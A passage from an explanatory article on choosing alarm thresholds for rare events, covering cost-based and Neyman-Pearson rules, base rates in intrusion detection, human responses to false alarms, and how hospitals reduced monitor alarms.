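The 1.5 is the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross. The rarity of harmful transcripts raises the threshold by 3.07, and the serious harm from a miss lowers it by 2.30. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. A strict threshold makes sense because bombs are very rare, but missing a bomb would be a disaster, which calls for a lenient threshold.

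At 2.27, the detector catches 77 harmful transcripts and raises roughly 11,600 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 150 is correct, but no other threshold gives a lower total loss. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, gives an equivalent rule. A case is flagged when its probability of being a real event exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined losses from a false alarm and a miss. Here that probability is 1 in 1,001. If a miss really is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to look at a transcript that is almost certainly harmless, so low precision alone does not prove that a threshold is badly set.

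If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold rises to 4.57. The detector then raises about two false alarms a day and catches six of the 100 harmful transcripts. This threshold also gives the highest share of correct decisions, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless.

The rule also works backwards. Anyone who picks a threshold has implicitly put a price on a miss, whether or not they thought about it:

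| Threshold | Cost ratio at which it is the best choice (miss : false alarm) | Total daily cost if the ratio is 1,000 : 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,200 : 1 | 38,600 |
| 2.27 | 1,000 : 1 | 34,900 |
| 3 | 110 : 1 | 51,300 |
| 3.3 | 45 : 1 | 62,300 |
| 4 | 5.5 : 1 | 84,200 |

If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, then having no detector and missing all 100 harmful transcripts would be as bad as 100,000 false alarms. A company that sets the threshold at 4 because its reviewers are tired of false alarms is acting as though a miss were only five or six times as bad as a false alarm, which it may not believe.

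The calculation assumes that someone reads every alarm and acts on it properly. At a threshold of 2.27, that means handling about 11,700 alarms a day, and if there are too few reviewers to do this, the best threshold is different. The rule also assigns every false alarm the same fixed penalty. If false alarms make people less attentive to correct ones, each does more harm than the minutes it wastes, and the best threshold is higher than 2.27.

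### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

It is often impossible to estimate with any confidence how much harm a false alarm or a miss will do. The usual alternative to weighing the two is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and catch as many real events as possible within that limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule, from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper on testing hypotheses. If the hypothesis is that a transcript is harmless, a false alarm means rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, and a miss means accepting it when it is false.

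Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-positive rate, the test with the highest recall flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. Suppose one detector flags every case with a ratio above 10, and a second detector has the same false-positive rate but flags a different set of cases. The second detector must leave out some cases above 10 and include some below 10. These two groups contain the same share of all harmless cases, since the false-positive rates are equal, but the group left out contains more harmful cases, so the second detector has lower recall.

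The cost-minimising rule and the Neyman-Pearson rule both set a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, but the first derives it from the costs of errors and the second from an allowed false-positive rate. If the company allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its threshold is 3.09, which gives 1,000 false alarms and 46 hits a day. By the reasoning in the previous table, this threshold is best if a miss is about 85 times as costly as a false alarm, so the company has implicitly made a judgement about costs. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

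The Neyman-Pearson rule also does not use the base rate. This is convenient when nobody knows how many harmful transcripts there are, but the threshold does not adjust when their number changes. If an organised campaign raises the daily number from 100 to 1,000, misses at the fixed threshold of 3.09 rise from 54 to 536. The cost-minimising rule would lower the threshold to 1.5 and miss only 67, but raise about 66,700 false alarms.

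Keeping to a limit on false alarms is harder than it looks, because one has to estimate the false-positive rate from a sample. The obvious method is to take some harmless cases and set the threshold so that 0.1% of them exceed it. But another sample would have given a slightly different threshold, and the true rate may well be above the limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in a simulation and proposes a correction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the steps. One sorts the scores of n harmless cases that played no part in training and considers the kth lowest score as the threshold. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the limit α is then at most

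v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j).

One picks the smallest k for which this chance, v, is acceptable, say at most 10%. The strictest threshold available is the highest score in the sample of n harmless cases, for which v is (1 − α)^n. No threshold therefore qualifies unless the sample has at least 2,302 harmless cases for a limit α of 0.1%, or about 230,000 for a limit of 1 in 100,000.

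Somebody also has to make sure that these cases are harmless. A random sample of 230,000 transcripts from the example would include about 23 harmful ones. If nobody removed them, their high scores would raise the threshold and lower the detector's recall.

### Why rare events need very low false-positive rates

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that detectors of computer break-ins need a false-alarm limit as strict as 1 in 100,000. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. At most two intrusions occur daily, and each affects about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is at most 2 in 100,000.

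Precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day and precision is 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent for most medical tests, there are 100 false alarms a day against at most two correct ones, and precision is about 2%. Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. Raising it from 70% to 100% can multiply precision by at most 1.43, while the false-positive rates of real detectors differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

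Axelsson assumed that the installation had a single security officer, who also had other duties and would tolerate about half of the alarms being false. He had no experiments on security staff to support that figure, but a different tolerance would change only the required false-positive rate, not the method of calculating it. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate can be no higher than recall multiplied by the odds of a real event. In the transcript example, this requires a threshold of about 4.25, at which the detector raises 11 false alarms a day and catches 11 of the 100 harmful transcripts. To catch 70% of them at Axelsson's false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector would need a d′ of about 4.8 instead of 3.

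Axelsson compared his requirement with the published results of three evaluations, using the best figure wherever they gave a range. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been correct in his installation. A few detectors came close to meeting his requirement. Most of these looked for signatures of known attacks or learned the normal patterns of a program's calls to the operating system, and he doubted how well the results would carry over to real networks. In one of the evaluations, recall fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

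The normal model probably underestimates the number of false alarms. At a threshold of 4, only the highest-scoring harmless transcripts cause false alarms, so a small group of unusual users can change the total. Suppose that one harmless transcript in 1,000 comes from people such as security professionals, whose requests look like an attacker's and have a mean score of 3. These 1,000 transcripts a day would hardly change the area under the ROC curve, but at a threshold of 4 they raise false alarms from 32 to 190 a day and reduce precision from one in three to one in 13. A company that tested its classifier only on ordinary conversations would not predict this increase.

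When harmful transcripts are this rare, a transcript that raises no alarm is almost always harmless, mainly because nearly all transcripts are. At a threshold of 4, 99.992% of the transcripts that raise no alarm are harmless, compared with 99.990% of all transcripts. A company could truthfully advertise the 99.992% figure even though its detector misses 84 of every 100 harmful transcripts.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, write that the base-rate problem is still a main cause of alert fatigue, more than two decades after Axelsson's paper. They cite measurements in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, a precision far below the 2% at which Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarm any more. The measurements come from one large organisation, though,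 and some attacks may have gone unrecognised among the other alerts.

One way around the problem is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that even when a good detector signals, the user may still be more likely to be normal than a hacker. It proposes waiting-time policies, so that a company neither acts on every signal nor ignores them all. Signal detection theory explains why a second signal can help so much. In the transcript example, a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 90. If two transcripts from the same user both score 3 and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 8,100. But the errors are often not independent, because a harmless user whose work looks suspicious one day will probably look suspicious the next. Waiting also means letting the user carry on in the meantime.

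## How people respond when most alarms are false

When many false alarms make people respond less to later ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, after the fable in which villagers stop answering a shepherd boy's false cries. The standard reference is Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it and then threatened them again, and they showed less fear the second time.

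Fear is only loosely related to how people respond to an alarm, so later researchers measured the responses themselves. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people reacted more slowly to warnings that were less often correct. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

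Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true lowers accuracy when the alarms all look alike. If three alarms in four are true, someone who treats every alarm as true is right 75% of the time, while someone who treats a random three quarters of them as true is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If true alarms are rare, matching also means ignoring most of them. The detector in the table of 10,000 cases raised 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so someone who matched and couldn't tell them apart would answer only seven or eight of the correct ones.

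People match even when they have money at stake and the outcomes have no pattern, according to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016). Many of the matchers rated the all-or-none strategy as better once someone described it to them, so matching seems to be an intuitive habit that people can overrule by thinking. But alarms in real workplaces usually differ from one another. A nurse who answers a quarter of her alarms may be choosing the quarter that sound serious, which is much better than answering a random quarter.

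### Compliance and reliance

A detector also affects what people do while it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a warning indicator to help with a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (staying passive while it is silent). Meyer developed the distinction in a later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

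Ideally, compliance would depend on how often an alarm is correct, and reliance on how often silence hides a real event. The table of 10,000 cases shows why false alarms should mainly affect compliance, and misses mainly reliance:

| | Alarms that are correct | Silences that hide a real event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original detector | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| Twice as many misses | 7.5% | 0.22% |

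When most alarms are false, doubling the number of false alarms nearly halves the chance that an alarm is real, but it hardly changes the chance that there is a problem when no alarm sounds. Doubling the number of misses doubles the chance of a problem when no alarm sounds and has little effect on whether an alarm is likely to be real. A person who has learned these rates should therefore comply less with alarms as false alarms increase, and watch more closely as misses increase.

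### False alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They paid 32 students to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a button when the gauge's value left a safe range. The range changed on every trial, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 test trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

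One group had no aid. The other three each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but also raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two imperfect aids were both right in 60% of trials. Each one's miss rate equaled the other's false alarm rate, so under the normal model they had the same d′ and differed only in threshold. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

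| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students' d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures (s) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a correct alarm (s) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Correct alarms the students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms the students accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
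| Failures the aid missed but the students caught | – | – | – | 95% |

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but the students still accepted 93% of the correct alarms. They took about four times as long to do so as students with the perfect aid, and Dixon and his co-authors infer that they checked the gauge before they agreed. Misses had no visible effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

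The effect on reliance was less expected. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid raised an alarm. Their joystick control suggests that they kept looking at it. In the seconds before any failure or alarm, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. False alarms had therefore harmed reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier drone simulation with eye tracking, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

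Dixon and his co-authors offer several possible reasons. People notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, or at all, so false alarms may damage trust in the whole system. People may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. The interruptions themselves may also be to blame, since the group whose aid was prone to false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 for the group with the perfect aid and eight for the group with the miss-prone aid. In some experiments, but not all, misses slightly reduced compliance too.

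The paper concludes that false alarms harm performance more than misses do, but this depends on the set-up. Each group had only seven or eight students in the analysis, and the difference in tracking error between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. More importantly, the students had the gauge in front of them, and those with the miss-prone aid caught about 96% of all failures although the aid flagged only 20%. A nurse in another room has no such way to catch what an alarm misses, and in a hospital a missed emergency does far more harm than a needless visit. The experiment is good evidence of how false alarms affect attention and speed, but much weaker evidence of where to set a threshold.

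### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined the results of 20 studies of diagnostic aids, which indicate whether something is wrong. They estimated that people do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid. The studies used tasks such as monitoring gauges while flying a simulated drone.

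Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment fall below this limit, but only the result for the aid prone to false alarms clearly supports it. Students using that aid detected failures significantly less well than students with no aid and took more than twice as long. Students using the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group in detection or speed. Seven students are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and their average d′ was lower than the unaided group's, at 2.61 against 3.03. Still, a single reliability figure can't describe two aids with such different effects.

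An aid well above the limit may also help little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged signals with an aid whose d′ was 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if half the cases were real and both types of error were equally common. Participants evidently gave the aid too little weight, since they performed close to the worst of the models used for comparison and used the aid much less efficiently than people working in pairs use each other's judgments.

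The 70% estimate also does not carry over to rare events, because reliability here means the share of all verdicts that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm. In the transcript example, a threshold of 4 produces 32 false alarms and 84 misses in a million transcripts, so the detector is 99.988% reliable even though two thirds of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be slightly more reliable, with only 100 errors. The estimate is also not a minimum for precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. The aid prone to false alarms was 60% reliable and had a precision of 56%.

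### Air traffic control and other exceptions

Controllers who direct aircraft between airports receive a conflict alert when the system predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in records of 495 such alerts from live operations. They found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and adds that facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

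Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic on a radar screen and plan ahead, so they learn little from the alert and can easily dismiss one that contradicts what they see. Consistent with this explanation, they relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise.

This is strong evidence that frequent false alarms need not make experts miss true ones, because it comes from professionals at work. It is weaker evidence that they never do, because the five centres had about 270 true alerts between them, and a small increase in ignored alerts could have gone unnoticed. Even the worst centre also had a far smaller share of false alarms than the hospital units in which 87 to 99% of alarms needed no action.

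Unanswered alerts are poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route between airports were nuisances. They based the estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that controllers ignored could count as a nuisance.

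Laboratory results also vary. Meyer's students complied too much, adjusting only partly to the quality of the warnings and responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment, especially when the display combined the warning with the information they had to judge. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that a traffic alert with four false alarms for every miss improved performance in a cockpit simulation. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not.

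How easily people can check an alarm may explain some of these differences. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested an aid for people who inspect products for faults, and found that its false alarms did no harm. The paper attributes this to the task, in which a product either met a clearly defined standard or did not, with no harmless irregularities to confuse the inspector. The aid's misses were harmful, and in one condition participants overlooked 43.1% of the faults it had missed. The students with the miss-prone aid, who knew it would miss most failures, overlooked 5%.

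### Rare targets and the low-prevalence effect

People miss rare events even when no detector has given them false alarms. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how many of the pictures contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The effect matters for anyone who reviews mostly false alarms, because a reviewer can look at the evidence for a correct alarm and still dismiss it.

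Signal detection theory applies to human searchers as well as to detectors. When targets are rare, searchers may be less able to tell them from other objects (a lower d′), or they may demand more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold, which psychologists call the criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these explanations. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d′ did not change reliably. The shift was larger when targets were rarer, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

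A sensible observer would make some of this shift. For a searcher with a d′ of 3 who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold is 1.5 when half the pictures contain a target, and the searcher misses 7% of targets. When only 1% of pictures contain a target, the best threshold rises to 1.5 + ln(99) / 3, or about 3.03, and the searcher misses 51%. By that standard, the people in the 2005 experiment who missed 30% had shifted too little. But the calculation treats a missed weapon and a needless bag search as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold returns to 1.5.

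The meta-analysis probably overstates the effect. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that journals were less likely to publish weak results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Searchers can learn from this feedback how rare the targets are, but people in real screening jobs seldom get it.

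Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms, as one would expect from lowering a threshold. Rewards may also work, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they diminish the effect.

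### Lapses of attention or a reasonable adjustment

Two explanations could account for a weaker response to alarms. People's vigilance, their ability to stay attentive while they wait for something rare, may decline. Or they may be fully attentive and have learned that most alarms are not worth answering. Both can lead to the same slow response on a given afternoon, but they predict different results if something changes:

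| Change | If vigilance has declined | If people have adjusted to low precision |
|---|---|---|
| More of the alarms are correct, with the same number of alarms and hours | Little improvement | Faster and more frequent responses |
| People take a break | Recovery | No change |
| Someone tells them that the alarms have become more accurate | Little improvement | Quick improvement |
| A trustworthy alarm of another type sounds | Slow response to it as well | Fast response to it |

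Few experiments separate the predictions cleanly. In the gauge experiment, the group with more false alarms also heard more alarms in total. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a test platform for security analysts that shares its name with Breznitz's book, avoids this problem by having each of its 51 participants classify 50 alerts, of which 25 were true for one group and seven for the other. The median participant finished in under 16 minutes, which left little time for vigilance to decline. But true alerts were rarer in the second group, so the low-prevalence effect could have made its members miss a larger share of them even if they did not distrust the detector.

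Some evidence suggests that people adjust to false alarms rather than tire of them. A decline in attention should make rare targets harder to distinguish, but the meta-analysis found a shift in the criterion and no reliable loss of d′. Nurses in the larger video study responded quickly to alarms for lethal rhythms and slowly to the rest, which would be hard to do if they were tired. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers were slower to move over for an approaching emergency vehicle after even one false alarm, which is too few to tire anyone. But drivers who had received two false alarms were no slower than those who had received one, even though the second should have further lowered a careful estimate of the warning's precision.

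*The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* reports an experiment in which wild Western Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls, either with a snake present or without one. Without a snake, the share of time the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. With a snake, it fell only from 72% to 56%, so repetition alone does not explain the decline. But the birds may have stayed alert because they could see the snake, not because it made the calls more believable.

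*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for lapses of attention. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering on the displays that contained a target, and those whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In statistical models that included mind wandering, the rarity of the targets did little or nothing to improve predictions of who missed them.

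Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, because the models were often close and two decades of research suggest that rarity also has a direct effect. They did not control when people's minds wandered, so boredom or a difficult display could have affected both the answers and the errors. Their result is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because mind wandering increased false alarms as well as misses, while a higher criterion reduces false alarms. The lack of feedback in their study may explain part of the conflict, since it would weaken the shift in the criterion and inattention would then cause a larger share of the misses.

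The evidence is thinner for people who review alarms all day. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring how much security analysts' accuracy falls over a shift, but the evidence they cite that long runs of false alarms worsen decisions comes from analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports.

Shorter shifts and more breaks should help people who miss alarms through inattention, but do little for people who have correctly learned that an alarm is usually false. Those people need more accurate alarms or a clear explanation of how much harm missing a real one would cause.

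## What hospitals changed to reduce alarms, and whether they missed more

The Joint Commission required hospitals to have policies on alarm settings but let them choose the settings. Hospitals have mainly tried widening the limits, adding a delay before the alarm sounds, fitting limits to each patient, removing duplicate and low-priority alarms, and using algorithms to suppress an alarm when the signal looks like an artefact (a disturbance from movement or a loose sensor).

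Widening a limit only raises the threshold. A delay, a fitted limit or an algorithm uses more information than a single reading, so it can remove false alarms while causing fewer misses than widening would.

### Wider limits

In a six-week pilot, a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center reset its alarms to "crisis" levels, such as a heart rate below 45 or above 130 beats per minute. Deborah Whalen and her colleagues published the results in 2014. According to AMN Healthcare's *Alarm Fatigue Pilot Shows More Technology Isn't Always the Answer*, average daily audible alarms fell by 89%, with the largest drop in heart-rate alarms. Noise on the unit fell from 90 to 72 decibels. The hospital bought no new equipment and later extended the approach to its nine other telemetry areas, as ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* reports.

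The Boston team also looked for harm and found no adverse cardiac events related to missed alarms. Code blue events, in which staff call a resuscitation team, fell by half. Code blues are a useful measure of harm because a patient whose heart stops needs the team whether or not an alarm sounded.

But six weeks on one unit is too short to detect a rise in rare harm. If 300 patients passed through the unit in that time and the new limits harmed one patient in 300, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no harm. A single unit also has few code blues in six weeks, so their number could easily halve by chance. The new limits may not explain the whole fall in alarms, since the hospital also adopted skin preparation and daily electrode changes, which reduce false alarms without changing any threshold.

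Wider limits could still have made patients safer if nurses responded better to the remaining alarms. In the earlier example, recall was 90% and staff responded to two thirds of the correct alarms. If wider limits reduced recall to 80%, staff would have to respond to 75% of them to catch as many events. The Boston nurses reported spending more time with patients, which makes a better response plausible, but the pilot's published outcomes do not separate the effect of better responses from that of lower recall.

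For blood oxygen, Masimo, a company that makes oxygen monitors, estimated the effect of many different settings on the same recordings. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* describes its analysis of 32 million readings from surgical wards in ten hospitals. Oxygen saturation was below the usual limit of 90% for 4.4% of the time, or 63 minutes per patient per day. Masimo assumed that the average dip lasted 15 seconds, which gives about 250 alarms. The daily counts below apply its percentage reductions to that figure:

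| Low-oxygen limit | Delay | Fall in alarms | Alarms per patient per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | None | – | 250 |
| 88% | None | 45% | 138 |
| 85% | None | 75% | 63 |
| 90% | 15 s | 70% | 75 |
| 88% | 15 s | 85% | 38 |
| 85% | 15 s | 94% | 15 |

Masimo recommended a limit of 88% with a 15-second delay, and claimed that this preserved the alarms that need action. Its data can't support that claim because they don't record which patients needed help, as Masimo acknowledges in the paper. With a limit of 85%, a patient could spend an hour at 86% without setting off an alarm, and clinicians would need more than the readings to judge whether that matters. The sample is also small, since 32 million readings at one per second are equivalent to monitoring one patient for only about 370 days.

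Two hospitals cited in the same paper tried lower oxygen alarm limits on real wards. Johns Hopkins lowered the limit from 90% to 88% in a step-down unit, which treats patients who no longer need full intensive care, and oxygen alarms fell by 63%. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center set the limit at 80% on a 36-bed orthopaedic ward, with a 15-second delay before the bedside alarm sounded and another 15 seconds before the system paged a nurse. The ward had about four alarms per patient per day, half of them because someone had taken off the sensor so that the patient could walk.

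At Dartmouth, calls for the rapid response team fell by 68% and transfers to intensive care by 50% compared with the previous year. But the hospital introduced the monitoring system and the 80% limit together, so its results suggest only that a system that alarms at 80% is better than what the ward had before. They don't show whether a limit of 88% or 90% would have caught more patients in time, or exhausted the nurses with alarms.

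### A delay before the alarm sounds

With a delay, the monitor sounds an alarm only if a reading is still outside the limit a set time after crossing it. This prevents alarms for short events but makes alarms for longer ones slightly late. It works well when most false alarms are brief and most real emergencies last. In the table above, a 15-second delay at a limit of 90% removes nearly as many alarms as lowering the limit to 85%, but a patient who stays at 86% still sets off an alarm.

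Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, reprints a study of delays that he published with Markewitz and Westenskow in 2009. An observer sat in the rooms of patients on ventilators in a Utah intensive care unit for 200 hours and recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. The researchers sorted the alarms by what staff did:

- 23% were effective, meaning that someone took action within five minutes.
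- 36% were ineffective, meaning that nobody came in response.
- 41% were ignored, meaning that staff deliberately took no action or merely silenced the alarm.

The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. Using the recorded durations, the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would remove half of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay would remove 67%. They also proposed that ventilators detect routine care, since suctioning, washing, repositioning and oral care had caused 152 of these alarms. Combining this with the 19-second delay would reduce the ineffective and ignored alarms from 934 to 274. The delay alone would leave about 308, so detecting routine care would add little, presumably because most alarms caused by routine care were short.

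Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, asked whether such a delay would be safe. The study could not answer this because the researchers never tried the delay on patients. The observer watched 22 patients, and only 61 alarms, about 5%, led to action on the patient's condition rather than on the equipment. Even if all 61 had lasted longer than the 19-second delay, up to 5% of such alarms in general could still be shorter. The calculation also counts alarms that staff ignored as safe to remove. Some of those may have deserved a response, and removing them would then be a miss.

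A nineteen-second delay is short compared with the median response of 10.4 minutes in the larger video study of children's nurses, but long for a patient whose heart has stopped. Pierson suggests that alarms for asystole (no heartbeat) and apnoea (no breathing) should sound at once. For other rhythms, hospitals can base the delay on how long an episode has to last before it needs treatment. Using the San Francisco data, Drew and colleagues calculated that requiring ventricular tachycardia to last ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms. The 12 episodes long enough to need treatment would still have set off an alarm, 20 seconds before they reached the guideline's limit.

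Any fixed alarm delay can miss repeated short events. If a patient's oxygen drops for 12 seconds every minute, an alarm with a 15-second delay would never sound, although the pattern may be a sign of trouble. The alarm delay can also add to the lag from the oxygen monitor, which already averages its readings over several seconds. Masimo advises against averaging over more than 16 seconds because this can hide significant drops.

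### Limits fitted to the patient

A single limit for a whole ward is too tight for some patients and too loose for others. If the alarm sounds when oxygen saturation drops below 90%, a patient whose saturation is normally 93% sets it off after a drop of just over three points, while a patient who is normally at 98% sets it off only after a drop of just over eight. A fitted limit applies to the change from the patient's own normal level. Because this changes the score and not just the threshold, it can reduce both false alarms and misses.

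The monitoring software by Misro and colleagues accepts an oxygen saturation of 86% or more in a patient with documented chronic lung disease, but starts to evaluate other patients when their saturation falls below 94%. Compared with the usual limit of 90%, this is looser for patients with chronic lung disease and tighter for the others.

Nurses can also set limits for each patient by hand, but this takes time. Masimo therefore proposed an adaptive alarm that continuously recalculates a patient's normal level and sounds when the reading falls well below it. A slow decline would lower the normal level too, so the system also has a fixed lower limit and sounds after smaller falls as the normal level approaches that limit. Masimo reports that this method reduced alarms about as much as an 85% limit with a delay, and could still detect falls to between 85% and 90%. But the company tested it on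 the same recordings as before, so it again had no count of patients who needed help.

A patient's usual reading may also be a symptom. A heart-rate limit of 150 would have suited the San Francisco patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, but it would prevent a valid alarm for a patient whose heart rate is 135 because of an untreated infection. To adjust limits safely, someone therefore has to work out why the reading is abnormal, which an algorithm that only tracks the average does not do.

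### Removing duplicate and low-priority alarms

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that switched off its atrial fibrillation alarm because the alarm for an irregular heart rate also caught this rhythm. Removing a duplicate alarm reduces noise without increasing misses, as long as the remaining alarm sounds whenever the deleted one would have. The unit also switched off a tone that announced the end of every blood-pressure measurement.

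The unit also changed several alarm limits and delays and retrained its nurses. According to the paper's title, these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Nurses can find alarms just as tiring when there are fewer of them, especially if most still need no action.

Low-priority alarms are often true, so hospitals may silence them rather than delete them. In 2014, a 56-bed medical intensive care unit turned off the sound for premature ventricular contractions (early beats from the heart's lower chambers) but kept the message on the screen. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes this change and another in 2016, when the unit adopted Masimo's recommended oxygen limit of 88% and 15-second delay.

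Turning an alarm into a silent message does not change the monitor's recall, but staff are more likely to overlook the message. Silent messages can also cause harm. Nearly 80% of the technical alarms in San Francisco were silent, and Drew and colleagues point out that many concerned problems nurses did not know how to solve. For example, few nurses know that a "Lead I" failure requires checking the electrodes on the right and left arms.

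### Algorithms that suppress artefacts

A hospital can leave a monitor's alarm settings unchanged and add a second program that checks each alarm against other signals. For example, a flat trace of the heart's electrical activity sets off an alarm for asystole, meaning the heart has stopped beating. If the pressure in an artery still rises and falls with a regular pulse, the heart is beating and an electrode has probably come loose, so the program can suppress the alarm.

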